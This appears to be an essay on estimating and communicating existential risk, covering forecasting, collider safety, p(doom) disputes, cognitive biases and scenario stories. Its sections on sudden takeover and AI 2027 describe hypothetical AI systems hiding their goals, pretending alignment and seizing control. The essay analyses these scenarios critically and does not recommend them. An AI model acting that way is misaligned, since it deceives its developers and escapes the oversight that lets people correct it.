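An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

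Defenders of forecasting answer that governments regularly have to judge risks without a good reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, for example, yet officials have to judge whether the war in Ukraine will turn nuclear. Forecasters did well on the invasion itself. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But forecasters could draw on Russia's earlier invasions of its neighbours, and they have no such precedent for an AI taking over a country.

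Even plentiful data may not make an estimate much more reliable. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population to get a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over fifty years. The curve fits death tolls that vary by a factor of about a thousand, but titotal had to extend it by another factor of ten million. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Beard and colleagues describe a worse case, in which two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, governments should also discard many pandemic estimates.

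A probability can also be based on theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an impact's energy to the damage it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing similar for AI, and it's hard to disagree with them. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people would lose control of it.

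Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks from a forecaster's track record. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. Fay reports it exactly. Greg does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even for one-in-a-million events. If the two forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Fay would need about a trillion forecasts before her better Brier score became clear.

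That conclusion is too strong. Greg's error is hard to see in his average score because ordinary events dominate it, but anyone who looks only at his 1% forecasts will find the error fairly soon. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, the probability of none of them happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 non-events in a row would already look suspicious. However, those events would be things like bank failures and coups, and someone with an excellent record on bank failures might be hopeless at forecasting superintelligence. The track record fails for AI mainly because there is no reference class.

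### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They say restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they gave little attention to how forecasters might be underestimating the danger.

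In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers' own managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

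Price uses the case to answer the complaint that AI has no objective probabilities. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. But as he admits, they had designed the part they were worried about. They also had data on it, and a delay would have been a small sacrifice compared with halting AI research.

For AI, Price suggests the safety of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, even if an estimate of 0.4% were a thousand times too high, the actual risk would still be alarming. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it relies on the very estimates they reject.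 But it should persuade someone who thinks the estimates are poor but not worthless, and so can't confidently say that the risk is below one in 10 million.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Very low estimates deserve suspicion too. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider how to interpret a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. The chance that they have made a mistake is usually far higher than one in a billion.

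Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chain rule turns each term into a product:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

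or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they were wrong.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on calculating them correctly.

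Scientists can also calculate correctly from a flawed model. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The theory behind the model may also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

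A flaw in an argument for a one-in-a-billion risk could mean that the true risk is lower or higher, but there is far more room above that estimate than below it. For high estimates, the effect goes the other way. If an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and only a 5% risk if it is, the total falls to about 65%.

The formula doesn't give a value for P(X | not A). Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so this step always needs a guess. A rough guess is enough to show that a one-in-a-billion estimate for colliders is far too confident, but for AI the guess can make up most of the resulting probability.

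### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Around 2000, physicists had to answer this question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. They also argued from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or any visible stars.

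One team used the cosmic-ray evidence to put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. He stressed that this was an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true risk could have been zero. But the team had also claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, and their limit allows a risk of 2 in a billion per year, which over that time would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

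A second team described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized the remark, they withdrew it and said that they relied on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to get approval again.

The cosmic-ray argument also had a flaw that went unnoticed until Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if colliders or cosmic rays tended to destroy planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit was actually lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Even so, Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that a careful safety argument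 can contain a serious mistake. They also counted about 30 steps in the first team's argument. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the team was trying to calculate.

The physicists who assessed black holes at the later Large Hadron Collider did better, because they gave several arguments. They argued that any black hole would evaporate. They added that one that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown it to be harmless. Finally, they argued that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't want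 it treated as final. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would still have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was.

### What happened when forecasters argued it out

Cosmic-ray collisions in nature help bound the risk from particle colliders, but no comparable evidence exists for AI. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantified existential hazards, and every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. The best that researchers can do is choose carefully whom to ask and make them defend their answers.

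The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in late 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds, with money for those who succeeded. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Here are the estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor give them:

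| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the group gave estimates below the figure in the first column, and a quarter gave estimates above the figure in the last. After months of argument, the experts' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The organizers reported that few people had changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to different general worldviews.

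Narayanan and Kapoor found the forecasters' written reasons more informative than their numbers. Some forecasters speculated that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation but don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's.

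If Beard and colleagues had to trust one of the groups, they would choose the superforecasters, who have often beaten specialists at predicting world events. But they note that this advantage shrinks considerably for events more than a year away, and this question looked up to 78 years ahead. The forecasts also predate GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

titotal suspects that modesty pushes many estimates up. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, and so give it a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In the multiple-stage fallacy the same modesty makes the total too low, so which way modest people err depends on how someone asks the question.

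### How an assumption became an estimate

People tend to forget where a number came from. The British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year in order to set how much weight to give people in the distant future, who might never exist. That implies a chance of about 9.5% per century, but nobody had tried to measure the risk.

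The consultant Peter Sandman traced the figure's later use in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). In a 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project wrote that the review had "suggested" the figure. In large type on another page, the group called it an "estimate" and added that, if it was right, a typical person's chance of dying in an extinction was over five times their chance of dying in a car accident. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison. A critic on Tumblr then looked up the original, and both the group and the magazine issued corrections. The magazine's correction gave the assumption as a .01 chance per year, which was ten times too high.

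Sandman thought the group had handled the mistake well and that its main point still held, because people can sensibly prepare for a disaster without knowing how likely it is. But four years later, Beard and colleagues listed the figure among individual opinions about the overall probability of extinction.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. The physicists had argued in their report that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but they gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up, and said it was much too high.

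Probabilities also lose their meaning when people convert them back into words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousand times lower.

### The quarrel over p(doom)

Some of the harshest critics of p(doom) fear AI a great deal. Yudkowsky had spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of powerful AI. He complained that they began exchanging p(doom)s just as they seemed to be listening. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his objections.

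He thinks a useful probability has to be conditional on what people do. A 30% risk if governments do nothing and a 30% risk after they have tried everything call for very different responses. He also says that people who give the same number may expect entirely different futures. Suppose Ana and Tom both say 20%. Ana gives a 20% chance that anyone will build superintelligent AI this century and is certain that it would kill everyone. Tom is sure that someone will build it and gives it a 20% chance of killing everyone. If a company builds it, Ana's estimate rises to 100% and Tom's stays at 20%.

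His other objections concern what the question does to people. Most of them have had no training in calibration, and forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. He had already written in 2008 that "numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people shouldn't turn a hunch into something that looks like a calculation. And he thinks p(doom) now works like an astrological sign, as a label for what sort of person someone is. (Others think it mainly gives people something to do with their anxiety.)

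*Stop talking about p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, adds that people use the term for different events, such as AI killing everyone within ten years, within two hundred years, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence. One reader gave an example of the confusion this can cause. Alice says 90%, meaning that humanity will lose control of its future. Bob says 5%, meaning that everyone will die. Alice concludes that Bob expects things to go well, although he thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and is willing to accept it.

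These problems are easily fixed by stating which event, period and conditions the number covers. A commenter on the post about Yudkowsky defended estimates of this kind. He argued that people working to prevent an AI takeover need a rough idea of how its likelihood depends on whether AI systems scheme against people, and on whether the leading company is careful and has a three-year lead. Otherwise it's hard for them to decide which problem to work on. Giving a separate number for each case meets Yudkowsky's demand for conditional probabilities.

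A crude number can still be useful in conversation. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. A listener could see why they wanted different laws without knowing exactly what either meant by doom, but would learn much less from a difference between 30% and 40%.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their p(doom). Readers objected that he hadn't said whose policy he meant or how low the remaining risk would have to be. One compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. To answer it, people have to say what they think should happen, which they don't have to do when they give a p(doom). But they also have to judge whether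 a policy would work well enough, which again requires estimating probabilities.

### What the numbers are needed for

Beard and colleagues think researchers can't avoid numbers, because they have to choose between dangers and because reducing one risk can increase another. They rated the available methods for rigour, for how well each handles uncertainty, and for how easily a small research group could use it. Some of their ratings were these:

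| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low |

In a structured discussion, experts share their estimates and reasons, then revise their estimates. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. Unlike a simple fault tree, it can represent one hidden cause that makes several safeguards fail together. Its builders still have to supply the probabilities, and when evidence is scarce, their guesses strongly affect the result. Beard and colleagues think both diagrams are mainly useful for showing how changing one part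 would affect the overall risk.

People can sometimes agree on the proportion by which a measure would reduce a risk even when they disagree widely about the total. Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%, and the superforecasters' to about 0.2%. Suppose a new safety test would halve the chance that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, and a treaty would cut by a quarter the chance that such a disaster leads to a permanent loss of power. If each measure affects only that step, the test halves the total risk and the treaty cuts it by a quarter, whichever set of estimates is right. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could therefore agree that the test reduces the risk more.

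They might disagree about how much to give up for the test. It would remove about 2.6 percentage points of risk on Carlsmith's numbers and about 0.1 on the superforecasters'. If it cost a few million dollars, both would buy it. If it meant halting AI research for ten years, the choice could depend on which total was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no government has good enough evidence to settle that.

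## Scenarios told as stories

Most people first hear about an existential risk as a story, and stories need details. "A nuclear war starts by accident" gives a reader little to picture, so a writer adds a faulty radar, a tired officer on the night shift and a president with six minutes to decide. Each detail makes the war easier to imagine but makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told, because an accidental war could start in many other ways.

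### The invasion of Poland

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters allow for this. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations.

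An invasion together with a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations, since relations break down in both cases. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people partly answer an easier question, which is how likely a diplomatic break would be if Soviet tanks did enter Poland. That conditional probability is quite high, and it raises their estimate for the whole story. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect on spending. Business students about to fly to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip, which included both flights.

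One reasonable objection to the Poland experiment is that each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of an invasion, and would sensibly have raised their estimate if someone had mentioned it. In that case the 0.14% was too low, and the story gave the second group useful information. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

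Other experiments avoid this problem by asking the same person both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it can't be larger than the first. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. When students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

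The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued from results like these that the supposed biases aren't biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies. Still, the health survey suggests a remedy for scenario writers, who can ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a nuclear war, and in how many of those a faulty radar starts it. Nobody can count the futures, but a person who answers both questions will at least notice if the second number is bigger.

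The conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy can both occur, even though they bias estimates in opposite directions, because people estimate probabilities in different ways. Someone who judges a whole story by how plausible it sounds will tend to overestimate its probability, while someone who multiplies cautious guesses for each step may underestimate it.

Yudkowsky also cites research showing that people overestimate the chance that seven events will all happen when each has a 90% chance, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events will happen when each has a 10% chance. If the events are independent, the actual chances are about 48% and 52%. Extinction is more like the second case, because any one of several disasters could cause it. But a list of possible disasters, including ones nobody has thought of, makes a poor story, so writers pick one disaster and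 describe it in detail.

Detailed reassurance can mislead people in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, prevent it from spreading, and build a shield that stops every attack. The plan sounds thorough, but it fails if any part fails.

### What people don't miss

A story also makes its omissions hard to notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using the kind of diagram engineers drew for the *Reactor Safety Study*. Their tree showed reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 starting failures and estimate how many came from each branch. Some people saw the full tree, and others saw a tree with three of its main branches missing.

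Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition | 14% | not shown |
| Mischief, such as vandalism | 5% | not shown |
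| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The last figure in the right-hand column should have been 47%. People mostly assigned the missing share to the causes they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

Experience helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years on the job gave "all other problems" 6% on the full tree and 22% on the shortened one, where they should have given it 44%. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about a subject still made the error, though a smaller one.

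Ord's table of existential risks has a branch of this sort for unforeseen risks from human activity, which he puts at 1 in 30. The car experiment is a reason to suspect that people set such figures too low, but it isn't proof, because the mechanics forgot causes they knew about, and there may be fewer undiscovered ways to destroy humanity than ways to stop a car from starting.

### How listing possibilities changes the total

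Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event can get different probabilities under different descriptions. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If H is one possibility and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

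P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Listing the particular ways in which something could happen, which they called unpacking, usually increases its support.

Suppose Nadia gives "humanity goes extinct this century" a support of 1 and "humanity survives" a support of 9. Her probability of extinction is 1/10, or 10%. Then she reads a report that describes an engineered plague, a nuclear war and an AI takeover. She had vaguely included all three before, but now they seem more real, so her support for extinction rises to 2 and her probability to 2/11, or about 18%. If the report had instead described several ways to survive and doubled her support for survival to 18, her probability of extinction would have fallen to 1/19, or about 5%. Either report could change her probability without telling her anything new.

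Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for a stomach infection, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and they gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

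In another test, doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues found no such excess when they asked medical students in Toronto about only two outcomes for the same man. Half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay and half his chance of dying there, and the averages were 78% and 21%, almost exactly 100% in total. This suggests that being asked about an outcome isn't enough to make people overestimate its probability. The result fits support theory, which attributes the excess to leaving some possibilities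 unnamed.

However, the theory doesn't hold in every case. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which people's estimates for two opposite outcomes added up to either more than 100% or less. The evidence that unpacking affects people's judgments is stronger than the evidence for the theory's formula.

The effect can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus. When the researchers mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also mentioned infections and bleeding inside the skull, 32% did.

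Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. A report on extinction that followed this advice would describe how humanity might survive as fully as how it might die out, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne did with their four survival stories. A report with twenty pages on an AI takeover and one sentence on everything going well will probably raise its readers' estimates of the risk, even if every page is accurate.

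### Sudden takeover or slow collapse

The best-known AI scenario is a sudden takeover, in which a company builds a system far more capable than people, and the system hides its goals and then seizes control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as mass manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and a loss of trust in institutions. These harms make one another worse and weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

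This second story doesn't require any AI to seek power, so it falls outside Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which covers only power-seeking systems. The choice of story also affects where people look for warning signs. Those who fear a takeover will test individual AI systems for deception, while people who fear a slow collapse will watch elections, power grids and banks.

Her hypothesis has its own weak point, which is that societies also repair damage. After a big cyberattack, companies back up their data and governments tighten security, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can recover from them. A vivid description of slow collapse isn't evidence that AI will cause harm that quickly. Support theory even predicts that naming accumulative risk will raise people's estimate of the total risk without any evidence for it.

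Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed what researchers assume when they write about AI escaping human control. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about existential risk from AI, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment, regulation and the companies that own the systems. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Many described it as competing with humans, often citing its scores in games and tests, and a considerable number assumed that it would become conscious or self-aware. The papers very often calculated probabilities and dates, which the researchers think makes speculation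 look precise and its writers look like experts.

They did find exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that resource shortages and the laws of physics will slow the growth of AI. Another author, Leggett, compares an out-of-control AI to something he thinks already exists, a corporate market that manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

This result is partly due to the search terms. Bareis and colleagues looked for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", so they were bound to find many papers about AI as an independent agent. They also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, and they don't say how many of the 81 papers made most of the assumptions they criticize.

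Their conclusion is also stronger than their evidence. They call these futures "wishful worries" that policymakers needn't prioritize. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but filling the gap could make the danger look smaller or larger. A shortage of chips might give people more time to make AI safe. Competition between governments for scarce chips might also make each of them less willing to stop. (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have a related complaint about who gets to choose which risks the field studies.)

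### Stories that nobody puts a number on

Carlsmith described a course of events so that he could estimate its probability. Other people write scenarios for planning and deliberately give them no probability. Herman Kahn helped popularize this practice in the 1950s and 1960s as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. He wrote out how a nuclear war might begin, spread and end, so that officials would notice the decisions they might face. An official can notice that nobody has decided how the president should respond if a Soviet submarine destroys one American city, even without knowing how likely such an attack is.

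Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s most oil executives expected oil to stay cheap, but Wack's team wrote scenarios in which the exporting countries limited supplies and the price jumped. When Arab producers cut their exports in October 1973, Shell's managers had already considered how to respond. Wack's team avoided probabilities because they expected managers to pick the likeliest scenario and treat it as a forecast.

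Tversky and Kahneman would mostly have agreed with this. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that something was possible, and they objected mainly to using them to judge how likely it was. But planners can't completely avoid judging likelihood. A company that studies four futures out of thousands has already judged that those four deserve its attention. If a billion-dollar refinery would be needed in one of them and worthless in another, the company has to decide which to take more seriously.

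A third purpose of a story is to make people feel a danger they already know about. Slovic and colleagues write that people who live on flood plains often can't imagine a flood worse than the ones they remember, so they prepare only for those. Nobody remembers a human extinction, but a film or a novel might partly substitute for memory by helping people imagine one.

Slovic and colleagues also warn that a vivid film can distort people's sense of a risk, because people judge an event as more likely when they can easily picture it. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the possibility that genetic engineering might create dangerous new organisms. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical. Some of the biologists later regretted raising it.

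### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film that follows ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear war. Missiles rise from silos in the nearby fields, Soviet warheads arrive soon afterwards, and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness in a hospital without power. A closing message warns that a real war would probably be worse.

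Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives feared it would. But when the political scientist William Adams and his colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast, they found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy. Two other political scientists, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change what they wanted the government to do.

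These studies measured opinions over a short period, and a film can affect one powerful viewer more than the average one. President Reagan saw the film a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Some people give the film part of the credit, though he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and many other things happened between 1983 and 1987. In the same diary entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to maintain a deterrent and make sure that there was never a nuclear war. A disarmament campaigner might have felt just as depressed and concluded that the missiles in Kansas should be removed.

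The film did contain information. A viewer who had imagined nuclear war as one big explosion could learn that many people would survive the blast and die weeks later, when no hospital could treat them. That is a good reason to dread a nuclear war more. It says nothing about how likely one is, and a viewer who came away expecting war within the year would have confused the two. (Psychologists use the term probability neglect for reacting to how bad an outcome feels with little regard to how likely it is.)

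### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, is meant to be both a forecast and a gripping story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland (the forecaster who had reviewed Carlsmith's report), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates first programming and then AI research. By late 2027 its systems are far more capable than people and only pretend to share their makers' goals, while a Chinese rival is close behind.

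The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can understand. Humanity survives, but a small group of people holds enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were aiming for accuracy. They based the story on trends in computing power and AI abilities, war games and comments from experts, and they published long appendices. They also thought that having to write down what happens next would make them notice things a vaguer forecast would miss. For example, someone who predicts "a race with China" doesn't have to say where China gets its chips, but someone writing the next chapter does. *AI 2027* may have other faults, but it doesn't have the gap that Bareis and colleagues found in the journals.

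"AI 2027" contains dozens of dated events, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, as Tversky and Kahneman described. Its authors didn't expect it to come true in full. The title is also misleading, because it suggests a more confident forecast than they made. Several of them thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the big changes, which is compatible with thinking that the changes would probably come later. Kokotajlo gave even odds that they would come by 2028, and some of his colleagues chose later dates.

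The blogger titotal examined the calculations behind the dates and found a more basic problem. One version of the model assumed that AI progress would keep speeding up, in a way that led it to predict superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how good AI was at the start. The team accepted some of his criticisms and revised the model. Most readers of the story would never have found the fault, because a well-told story doesn't show how much it depends on the shape of one curve.

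In early 2026 the team graded the story's predictions for 2025. They estimated very roughly that measurable progress had been 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. If progress continued at that speed, an event the story places in March 2027 would happen about a year later.

This is much better than usual, since few writers about the future check their predictions at all. But the early chapters are mostly about better AI assistants and more spending on data centres. The later ones depend on further claims, especially that the systems will secretly work against their makers and that nobody will stop them in time, and these could be wrong even if all the early predictions are right. A reader who has watched the early chapters come roughly true may find the ending more believable than that success justifies.

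The story's emotional effect has the same weakness as that of *The Day After*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted readers to fear a race that nobody can safely win. But the Chinese rival steals OpenBrain's technology and stays only months behind, so a reader could easily finish the story more afraid of China than of the AI. That reader might then want the American company to go faster, which is the choice that leads to everyone's death in the first ending.

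## Why numbers can leave people unmoved

According to the psychological version of the emotional critique, people act largely on what they feel, and huge numbers of deaths and tiny probabilities produce very little feeling. The critique starts from cases like the mother who accepted that her son had a 10% risk of lung damage but lacked visceral conviction and kept sending him to the school. If the critique is right, an analysis that gives people only numbers won't get them to respond in proportion to the danger.

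This argument is about how minds work, not about whether the numbers are wrong or whether fear is a way of perceiving moral facts, as some philosophers believe. Experiments can therefore test it. They support its claim about large numbers fairly well, but its claim about small probabilities much less.

### Do people act on what they feel?

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for a common mental shortcut, in which people answer factual questions they know little about by relying on a quick sense that something is good or bad. In an experiment published in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits also judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. People linked risk and benefit even more strongly when they had to answer quickly. Yudkowsky noticed the habit in himself. When he first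 thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the subject in more detail, he expected about the same benefits but was worried about AI.

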